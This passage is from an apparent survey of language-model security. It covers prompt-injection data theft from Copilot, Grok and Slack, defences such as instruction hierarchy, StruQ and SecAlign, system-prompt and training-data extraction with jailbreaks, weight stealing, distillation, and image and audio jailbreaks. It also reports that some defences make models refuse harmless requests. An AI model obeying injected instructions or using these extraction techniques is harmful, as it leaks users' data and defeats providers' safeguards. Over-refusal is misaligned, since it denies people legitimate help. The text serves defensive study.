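In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" that September. Early demonstrations were mostly pranks, such as giving the model a text to translate that made it announce it had been hacked. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that hostile instructions could also reach a model through material it retrieves.

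Hidden instructions became more dangerous as companies connected models to private data. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri et al., 2024) describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on the assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The attacker posted instructions in a public channel that had no other members. When a colleague later asked the assistant for a secret from a private channel, its search retrieved both the secret and the instructions. The assistant replied with a link that contained the secret in encoded form, and clicking the link sent the secret to the attacker.

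In June 2025 Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single e-mail could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had patched the flaw the month before.

Two more demonstrations of data theft followed within days of each other in August 2026. In the first, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own Copilot site. The link ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's logged-in session. In tests, Copilot then searched a connected e-mail account, found a message containing a password and sent it to an outside server. It could also access calendars, stored files and earlier chats. A separate flaw let a web page write instructions into Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. Those instructions would affect later conversations, and changing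 a password would not remove them.

Varonis, a data security company, reported the problem to Microsoft in December 2025. Microsoft stopped such links from filling in the prompt box in February, according to Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked*, and released fuller patches on 18 August. Varonis has seen no sign that criminals used the attack. Varonis identifies the affected product as Copilot Personal, though some press reports, including Techzine's, name it as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Another flaw that Varonis found in 2026, SearchLeak, did affect the enterprise version.

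In the second case, Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa built a web page that stole data from users who asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to summarise it. Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* reports that Grok sent the user's name, location, subscription level and chat history to an address the attacker controlled. Utevsky had disguised the page's instructions to Grok so that filters inspecting the page would not recognise them.

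Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June. The company acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. The attack still worked on 19 August, 11 weeks later.

On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's enterprise assistant. Each begins with an e-mail that the victim doesn't have to open. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato Networks, the company behind the research, knows of no affected customers (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

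Researchers found all of these flaws before any known criminal use. The flaws show what was possible in products people were using, but not how often real attackers try such attacks or succeed.

### Training an order of authority

The instruction hierarchy is an order of authority that a developer trains into a model. In Wallace and colleagues' version, the developer's system prompt ranks highest, the user's messages come next, and tool outputs, including web pages, rank lowest. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it agrees with the higher ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should refuse to become a gardening adviser.

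They produced training examples for both situations. For instructions that agree, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into its parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to respond as if the lower-ranking text were absent. If x is the legitimate input, z is the injected text and y is a good answer to x alone, the loss is

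loss = −log p(y | x, z)

Training lowers this loss by making z irrelevant to the answer. When no correct response was possible without giving in to the attack, the training example contained a refusal.

To get realistic injections for web browsing, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write text that misled the first model. They treated every instruction on a web page as hostile. This simplifies training, but an agent that has to follow a manual needs a less strict rule.

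The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to system prompt theft by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also made the model sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests, which Wallace and colleagues expected more data to solve. GPT-3.5 is now only of historical interest, but OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini, and researchers are still extending it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines five levels of authority and treats violations of the highest level as the most serious.

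### Marking data as data

A model can follow an order of authority only if it can tell which text belongs to which level. StruQ, a defence that predates SecAlign, reserves special tokens to mark where the trusted instruction ends and the data begins. A filter deletes those tokens from incoming data, so an attacker can't imitate the boundary by typing them. The developer then fine-tunes the model, again with the ordinary supervised loss, on examples that have commands hidden in the data and the correct answer to the real instruction as the target.

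StruQ reduced the success rate of handwritten injections to nearly zero, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025). But Chen and colleagues report that over 50% of attacks succeeded against it when an automated search optimised the injected text.

The markers also have little effect on a model that hasn't learned to use them. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that businesses renting a model therefore can't rely on StruQ, and that they can't do hierarchy training without access to the model. They can repeat the developer's instructions after the user's message, which helps a little against hostile users but does nothing about instructions in retrieved documents.

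Another approach attaches the level of authority to every token. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the developer can add a second list that represents the token's source:

input at position i = embedding of token i + embedding of its level

The software assigns a priority level to the text of a web page, even when an attacker wrote that text. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) suggests that a signal of this level given only at the input may have limited effect after passing through many layers, so its method also supplies the signal inside the network.

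All these methods assume that the software labels text correctly. In the attacks described in *When Context Gets Root*, the program around the model breaks this assumption by taking text from a low level and presenting it again at a higher one, so the attacker doesn't need to forge markers or confuse the model. With the Copilot link, the attacker's prompt similarly arrived as if the user had typed it, so even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would have obeyed.

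### Preferring the right answer

Chen and colleagues think StruQ failed against optimised attacks because its training shows the model only what to do. Suppose a particular correct reply has a probability of one in a million, and a reply that obeys the injected command has a probability of one in ten thousand. Training on the correct reply could make it a thousand times more likely without making the other less likely, because the extra probability can come from any of the countless other ways the model could word its answer.

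SecAlign trains a model on examples that each contain an input with an injected command, a preferred response that answers the real instruction, and a rejected response that obeys the injected one. A program can assemble these examples from existing instruction datasets, so nobody has to compare responses by hand.

SecAlign suppresses obedience to hidden instructions using the loss from direct preference optimisation, which falls as training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct and obedient replies. With β set to 0.2, making the correct reply a thousand times more likely lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.22. If training also reduces the log-probability of the obedient reply by 20, the loss falls to about 0.005. Yoon and colleagues used the same loss to suppress refusals.

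Chen and colleagues trained models on two simple kinds of injection and tested them on more sophisticated ones. No handwritten attack succeeded. Success rates for optimised attacks were mostly below 10%, less than a quarter of those against StruQ. The strongest attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded 8% of the time. The tests were demanding because the simulated attacker had the model's full weights, which attackers of commercial assistants normally lack.

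They also reported that the models stayed as useful as before. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested versions of Llama-3-8B with each defence and reached a less favourable conclusion. The defended models' answers beat an undefended model's about half the time, which agrees with the original papers, but both defences made the model somewhat less useful on two other benchmarks. StruQ's results also varied with the attack, from a success score of 0.07 to the maximum of 1.00.

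*May I have your Attention?* then broke fine-tuning defences of this kind with attacks designed around the models' architecture. The low success rates of the attacks tested against SecAlign in 2024 are therefore good evidence that it resists those attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would resist new ones. Chen and colleagues have since used an improved version of SecAlign to build an open model with 70 billion parameters.

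### What an agent benchmark has to measure

Many of these experiments test only whether the model answered the wrong question. An agent can do more damage than a model that only answers questions, and has more opportunities to go wrong. AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024, gives agents jobs in simulated e-mail, banking, travel and workplace-chat accounts, and hides instructions in what their tools return. It records how often the agent completes the user's job and how often it carries out the attacker's. Both rates are necessary because an agent could avoid every attack by ignoring everything it read, but it would then be almost useless.

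As with jailbreaks, a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Resending a failed message may achieve nothing, but an attacker who can see why it failed can improve the next one. If a developer reports a 1% success rate for a single attempt, readers therefore learn little about how often a persistent attacker would succeed, particularly if the agent reads e-mail from anyone.

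### Better training or fewer permissions?

Some developers and researchers hope that training can make successful injections rare enough to tolerate, as spam filters have done with junk mail. Others think that only limits on what an agent may do can contain the risk. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) concluded from the two August cases that language models can't solve the root cause of prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have as thorough a fix as SQL injection, and advised organisations to focus on making attacks less likely and less damaging.

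The best evidence for limits comes from the Grok research, in which Adversa also tried the technique on Google's Gemini. Adversa got Gemini to write things that its safety filters would normally block. The data theft failed, though, because the tool that runs code for Gemini's chat service can't reach outside websites, Utevsky told The Register. Adversa therefore blames the software around Grok, which let a stranger's web page direct the use of tools, rather than the model itself.

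However, good limits are hard to design. Both Grok and Copilot leaked data by opening a web address that contained the stolen text, so a ban on sending e-mail would not have prevented the leaks. An assistant that can read the web can usually send data out too. A provider could restrict the assistant to addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, but this would break some legitimate tasks.

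An agent can leak data even when its permissions are cautious. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could send messages without approval only to its user's own inbox. Those messages could contain images stored on outside websites, and when the user opened one, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker. Willison calls preventing this kind of theft the biggest challenge in designing agents.

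Training has produced measured improvements, such as SecAlign's gains over StruQ. OpenAI's recent progress against jailbreaks also suggests that training against stronger simulated attackers can achieve much more than the early experiments did. But each result covers only the attacks the testers tried, and later researchers have repeatedly found others.

Training can also help against attacks that restricting a model's permissions can't prevent. For example, job applicants have hidden text in their CVs to get better ratings from AI screening systems. This attack works if the model gives a higher score, even if the model has no tools. Removing permissions can't help, because the model has to read the CV and write an assessment to do its job. The same applies to attacks that aim to produce a biased summary or a false product recommendation.

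The choice therefore depends on the harm. Rules enforced by software are the better protection against data theft or an irreversible payment. Against a misleading answer, an organisation has to rely on training, filters that search the text for hidden instructions, or a person who checks the result. Customers can also set some limits themselves. Varonis advises companies to review which accounts they have connected to Copilot and disconnect any it doesn't need, because a hijacked assistant can steal only from accounts it can open.

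## What can be extracted through the prompt interface?

A hijacked assistant leaks its user's data, but an attacker with an ordinary account can also extract information from the company that runs the model. This includes the developer's hidden instructions, text the model memorised in training, and part of its weights. A competitor can also copy the model's skills by training another model on its answers.

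### System prompts

A system prompt may contain much of the work that distinguishes a product from the general model it runs on, so many businesses treat it as a secret. It is hard to keep secret because the instructions are in the same sequence as the user's message, and the model can follow them only if its next token depends on them. Language models routinely copy, summarise and translate earlier text, and only a learned tendency stops a model from doing the same with its system prompt.

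A model's answers can also reveal its system prompt without quoting it. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) describes an earlier method that reconstructs a system prompt from the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) therefore counts any unauthorised reconstruction as a leak, even if it matches the original only in meaning.

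In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question 41 commercial models. The agent chose among 28 conversational strategies, favouring those that had worked before. The researchers report success on all 41, after an average of 4.8 turns for closed models and 1.3 for versions fine-tuned by the community.

Most of the real prompts were hidden, so an extraction counted as successful if repeated attempts and different strategies produced similar text. Consistent answers can still be wrong. About 27% of the models misidentified their developer, and a model reached through an API may have no system prompt except what the customer writes, in which case the extracted text may only reflect its training. The evidence is better for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which disclosed 6,973 tokens of instructions on request. The text recovered from one of its subagents closely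 matched the prompt that others had found by taking apart the published software.

Telling a model to keep its prompt secret doesn't help much. In a test on four models with known prompts, this instruction reduced the quality of the extracted text by 6.0%, while describing common attacks to the model reduced it by 18.4%. *PSM* (2025) automates the search for wording that blocks extraction without changing how the product behaves. A provider can also block replies that resemble the system prompt, but this check may miss paraphrases and may also block honest explanations of what the product does.

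Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend treating a system prompt as configuration that outsiders may recover. Passwords and customer records belong in software that checks who is asking. If the prompt contains only general guidance, a leak does little direct damage, though it can still help with a jailbreak. For example, an attacker who learns that the model gives fuller answers in an educational context can pretend to be asking for educational purposes.

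### Memorised training data

A model has memorised a text if someone can get information from the model about whether the text was in its training data. Extraction is stronger because the model must reproduce the text word for word, or nearly. The usual test for extraction is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it produces the other 50.

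The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it reproduces 50 tokens about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). At 0.99 per token, it reproduces them about 61% of the time. Each further copy of a passage in the training data raises these probabilities. Larger models also have more capacity to store particular texts, and earlier research found that memorisation increases with both repetition and model size.

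In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to repeat training data, and the longest exact passage was slightly over 4,000 characters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered far more from four models in commercial use in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers used the random-variation jailbreak that Hughes and colleagues had described. The table gives the best result for each model on the first Harry Potter novel.

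| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers had to infer from a model's output that it had been trained on a book. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words in the right order, allowing small gaps, because a coincidence of that length is practically impossible. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and every model failed to continue even its opening.

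These figures can't be used to rank the models, since each had different settings and the table shows single successful runs. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Most of the books tested were ones that an open-weight model was known to have memorised, yet most attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered no more than 10%. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the first chapter, so its score doesn't show whether it had memorised the rest.

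Fine-tuning can bring out memorised text that a chat model normally withholds. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They tested the models on summaries of other books, without supplying any of the books' text. Before this training, GPT-4o's outputs covered an average of 7.4% of a book and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After the three models were trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels, their outputs covered an average of 48.5% of a book by another author.

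This measure is lenient, however, because it combines 100 answers to each summary and counts any match of five words or more. Passages of over 50 words made up only 5.6% of the covered text and less than 3% of the average book. But models memorised long stretches of some books, and such passages made up 68.9% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's outputs.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that text resembling the pretraining data reactivates what the model already stores. Results from Llama 3.1 405B support this explanation. The version without chat training reproduced books readily, the chat version hardly did, and fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami restored most of the ability. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization,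 extraction, and copyright* (2026) agrees that fine-tuning can reveal earlier training data, but warns against confusing this with repetition of the fine-tuning data.

Refusals therefore hide memorised text without removing it. Output filters can still catch it, and Google's filter lowered some of Gemini's scores even after fine-tuning. However, these filters also interfere with legitimate quotation.

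Removing duplicates before training addresses the cause. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies, which also contribute to memorisation, are harder. A strict filter also removes useful repetition, such as standard legal wording that a model ought to know. Deduplication can't fully protect a famous novel whose sentences appear in thousands of reviews and essays, or a text that occurs once but that the developer trains on several times.

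### Was this record in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive even if the record's contents are not. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

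The simplest attack calculates the model's loss on the record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is low. This usually requires access to token probabilities. But a common phrase has a low loss whether or not it was in the data. Stronger attacks therefore estimate the loss to expect from a model that never saw the record, using reference models trained on other samples of data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) notes that this often takes too much compute for large models, since each reference model has to be pretrained. Its experiments with pretrained reference models showed that the attacks could succeed, but that their overall success was limited.

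Papers usually report an attack's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. Many high AUCs are doubtful because the members and non-members in the test differed in ways other than membership. If all the non-members are newer articles, for example, an attack can do well by recognising recent events. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods that never use the model have scored higher than published attacks on the same tests.

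Their alternative uses open models with public training data and saved intermediate versions. At a chosen point in training, the text the model has already trained on counts as members, and the text it will train on next counts as non-members. Both come from the same shuffled collection, so the main remaining difference is whether the model has trained on them.

Mismatched test data can make an attack look better or worse than it is. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared matched and mismatched versions of its benchmark across seven kinds of text. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of a simple perplexity attack by 0.29 and lowered that of another attack by 0.31. Subtracting a standard amount from a published score therefore won't correct it.

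Even a carefully measured AUC can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUC is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

which looks like failure, although in a dataset of 100,000 patients it would expose 1,000 people. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC don't measure the true risk from memorisation, and calls for a benchmark with several measures. One useful addition is the share of members an attack can identify while making almost no false accusations.

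### Why fine-tuning data is more exposed

Private records used for fine-tuning can be easier to extract than pretraining data, so a company can't assume its records are safe because attacks on pretraining data recover little. Pretraining passes over most of its trillions of tokens only a few times. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a few thousand examples, which has much the same effect as duplicating them. It also comes last, so no later training weakens what the model has learned. The records usually share a format, as a clinic's letters do, so an attacker can more easily guess how one begins.

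The attacker may also have an ideal reference model. If the company started from an open-weight model, anyone can download the original and calculate

log p_tuned(record) − log p_base(record)

Suppose the base model gives a real patient letter a log-probability of −60 and the tuned model gives it −20, a rise of 40. An invented letter in the same style might rise by only 15, from −60 to −45, because the tuned model has learned the clinic's style but not that letter. This comparison requires token probabilities from the tuned model, although reported training losses can give similar information. An attacker with only a chat window can still try to get the model to complete a letter.

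Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the result. It guarantees that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

Practical versions also allow a small probability that the guarantee fails. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. An attacker who starts out 50% certain that a record was in the data can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain that it was. The limit is 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99.97% when it is 8. At 99.97%, the guarantee alone provides almost no protection. Real attacks may fall far short of the limit, so a large ε doesn't prove that a model leaks.

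To get this guarantee, the developer caps the influence of each example on every weight update and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes training less accurate, especially on rare facts, which look much like the personal details the method is meant to suppress. Accuracy falls most with small datasets because there are fewer examples to average out the noise. Duplicates also weaken the protection. If a patient has 10 letters in the data and ε is 0.1 per letter, ε for the patient as a whole is 1.

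### Recovering a layer of the weights

Some APIs used to reveal enough about token probabilities for an outsider to calculate part of the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on OpenAI models that are now obsolete.

A language model's last layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers, where h is the model's hidden width, by a matrix W to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The software then converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but h is usually a few thousand, so every possible list of logits lies in a space with only h dimensions.

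Take a model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2. From two internal numbers a and b, its last layer calculates the logits (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). An attacker who can't see a, b or the formula sends three prompts and receives

- (1, 2, 3, 0)
- (3, 1, 4, 5)
- (5, 5, 10, 5)

The third list is twice the first plus the second. Any further list will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden width is 2. With a real model, the attacker sends more than h prompts and counts how many of the resulting lists are independent.

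The attacker can also use the same lists to find WG, where W is the layer and G is an unknown invertible h-by-h matrix. The attacker can't find W exactly, because for any such G, WG gives the same logits as W if the internal numbers change to compensate.

Carlini and colleagues used two features of OpenAI's API to recover the last layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens rather than their logits, but the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. Its logit bias setting let customers make chosen tokens more likely and so bring any token into the top five. The researchers also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths, and the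 researchers compared the weights they recovered from ada and babbage with the real ones.

This was a small part of each model. The researchers knew of no immediate practical use for it and saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers. The result mattered because two ordinary API features, used together, had revealed exact information about secret weights.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested blocking requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, which makes the attack about 10 times as expensive. Removing logit bias would stop it, but developers use that setting to keep outputs within a required format. Adding noise to the probabilities also works, but makes them less accurate for everyone who relies on them. A rate limit on requests that use logit bias is less attractive because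 an attacker can spread them over many accounts, so the provider would have to track requests across all its customers.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

A competitor that can reproduce a model's behaviour may not need its weights. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to give the same answers. Training uses the ordinary supervised loss, with the teacher's answer as the desired response. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model without permission.

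In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported larger figures and named more companies.

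| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The most valuable material was Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer, because a student model trained on it can learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and trained models on the replies. Some of those requests contained confidential data, so the customers may have been victims too.

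The US government supports the accusations. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and describe distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy. Some details are questionable. For instance, the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

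Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In June, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quoted Tian Feng, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said the whole industry uses distillation. Tian formerly ran a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accuses in its September report. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

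Tian's point that distillation is common doesn't address the charge of using false accounts. Anthropic bases that charge on account metadata, network addresses and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it cites the campaigns to support limits on chip exports to China. It is even harder to establish how much the copying helped. Only the accused companies could run a fair test, which would train the same student model with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic says its own experiments found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

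Rate limits are a weak defence against this kind of copying. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A programmer running an agent could plausibly send that many, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also block legitimate customers. Providers therefore look for signs of coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of similar prompts, and ask customers they suspect to prove their identity.

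Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so honest users see less of how it reached an answer. The US agencies suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. A customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it, which could seriously harm them.

None of these measures works well against a distiller who buys conversations. Some services that resell access to Claude save their users' exchanges and sell them to AI companies. Each exchange began as a real person's request, so it looks like ordinary use to the provider.

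## What do image and audio models add to the attack surface?

Many assistants now accept pictures and speech as well as text, which gives attackers two more ways to reach the model. Models that generate pictures, video or voices can also harm people who never use them, such as someone whose face they copy.

### Pixels are easier to adjust than words

An attacker who searches for a text jailbreak has to swap one token for another. Nothing lies halfway between two words, so the search must try many swaps to find one that helps. A pixel's brightness, by contrast, can change by a tiny amount, and an attacker with the model's weights can calculate which way each pixel should move. Let L be the loss on the answer the attacker wants, xᵢ one value in the image and ε the largest change allowed. Moving every value in its best direction changes the loss by about

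−ε × Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose the average slope of the loss is only 0.001 and no value moves by more than 3% of its range. The loss can then fall by about 4.5, which makes the answer roughly 90 times more likely, although a person might not notice the change to the image. This estimate is accurate only for small steps, so real attacks take many of them and recalculate the slopes each time.

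*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) compared text and image attacks on early models. On problems with a known solution, the better of two text search methods found a solution at most 31% of the time. Image attacks succeeded 100% of the time in making every open vision-language model in the study produce abusive text. Text searches have since improved, starting with one that Zou and colleagues published the same year.

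Sound offers attackers similar freedom. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, a 15-second recording contains 240,000 adjustable values.

### Why refusals may not carry over

Developers often build a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns an image into lists of numbers that the language model processes alongside word embeddings. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), the combined model typically inherits its refusals from the language model and gets little safety training on images, because harmful multimodal examples are hard to collect.

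The encoder's output vectors don't closely resemble word embeddings, so the model may not apply refusals it learned from text. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) finds that models with a wider gap between the two were less safe, and cites cases where even a blank image led a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three models written safety guidance and presented 100 harmful instructions either as text or inside an image. When the instructions were in images rather than text, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT, from 2.0% to 21.0% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision.

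The models may still detect the harm in requests they answer. When *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* strengthened a refusal feature found using text, Qwen3-VL's refusals of video jailbreaks rose by 59.4% without retraining. This fits the evidence from fine-tuning that a model can detect a harmful request and answer it anyway.

### Requests hidden in pictures

An attacker doesn't need to calculate pixel changes if the model can read text in images. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) used 313 harmful requests to test several published attacks that put a request into a picture. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for four of these attacks.

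| How the image presents the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.1V-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As plain text | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| As mirror-reversed text | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| In pieces across a collage | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| Within an invented scene | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

The image made a difference. GPT-4o answered 1.3% of the requests when they were sent as text alone and none when they were sent with an unrelated harmless picture, so it didn't share other models' weakness to blank images.

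Resistance to one attack does not reliably predict resistance to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked nearly every attack except the collage, where it did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o. Small details also affected the results, as two versions of the collage that differed in padding and borders had attack success rates of 60% and 41% on Gemma. The exact rates depend on the automated judge, and a second judge's results differed by up to 18 percentage points.

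### Do altered images work on closed systems?

In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) searched for small changes to a picture that made a model more likely to produce a set of 66 abusive sentences. An automated scorer flagged 33.7% of BLIP-2's responses with the original picture and 69.2% with the altered one. For MiniGPT-4, the figure rose from 28.0% to 66.4%.

*FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) presents this as a risk to small businesses. But both models date from 2023, their responses were often toxic to begin with, and Mia and Amini tested no closed system. The altered image scored 0.47 on a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, so the changes were less subtle than the publicity implies.

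An answer can be scored as harmful without giving useful help. In their example, BLIP-2 was supposed to explain how to roll through stop signs, but its advice included coming to a complete stop.

For years, researchers struggled to make an image that would jailbreak models other than the one used to create it. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports little success across more than 40 models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) did better by training one image to keep working after rotation and resizing, and by rewarding answers that had the intended meaning instead of exact wording.

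The researchers made their image on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it also had some effect on closed models. The attack success rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These are small, inexpensive models, and the researchers left out the most harmful requests. The attack also changed the wording of each request, so the image may not account for the whole increase.

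Making a model misidentify a picture is much easier. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used public CLIP encoders, which turn pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. They altered a picture until its numbers resembled those of a different picture or phrase. The attack also worked on closed systems, probably because different encoders learn similar visual features.

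Researchers altered eight photographs of real historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news", then asked six models whether the events were genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5%, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%. In another test, which used larger image changes, five of six models said that an acne drug known to cause birth defects was safe in pregnancy. Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise because the models could read the text.

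Refusal training can't prevent this, because the model answers normally but has misperceived the image. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in filters that decide whether an image is acceptable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows similar mistakes by newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), though individual examples don't establish how often they happen.

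### Hostile sound

An attacker can vary the accent, emotion and speed of a spoken request without changing its words. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, put 100 harmful requests to ten open-weight audio models. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 7.1% for plain speech and 37.6% for requests placed inside a story. It reached 45.8% when the researchers tried each request in several voices, languages and speaking styles and counted it as a success if any attempt worked.

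Defences made the models less useful. A warning in the system prompt cut the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%, but it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. Feng and colleagues did not test any closed systems.

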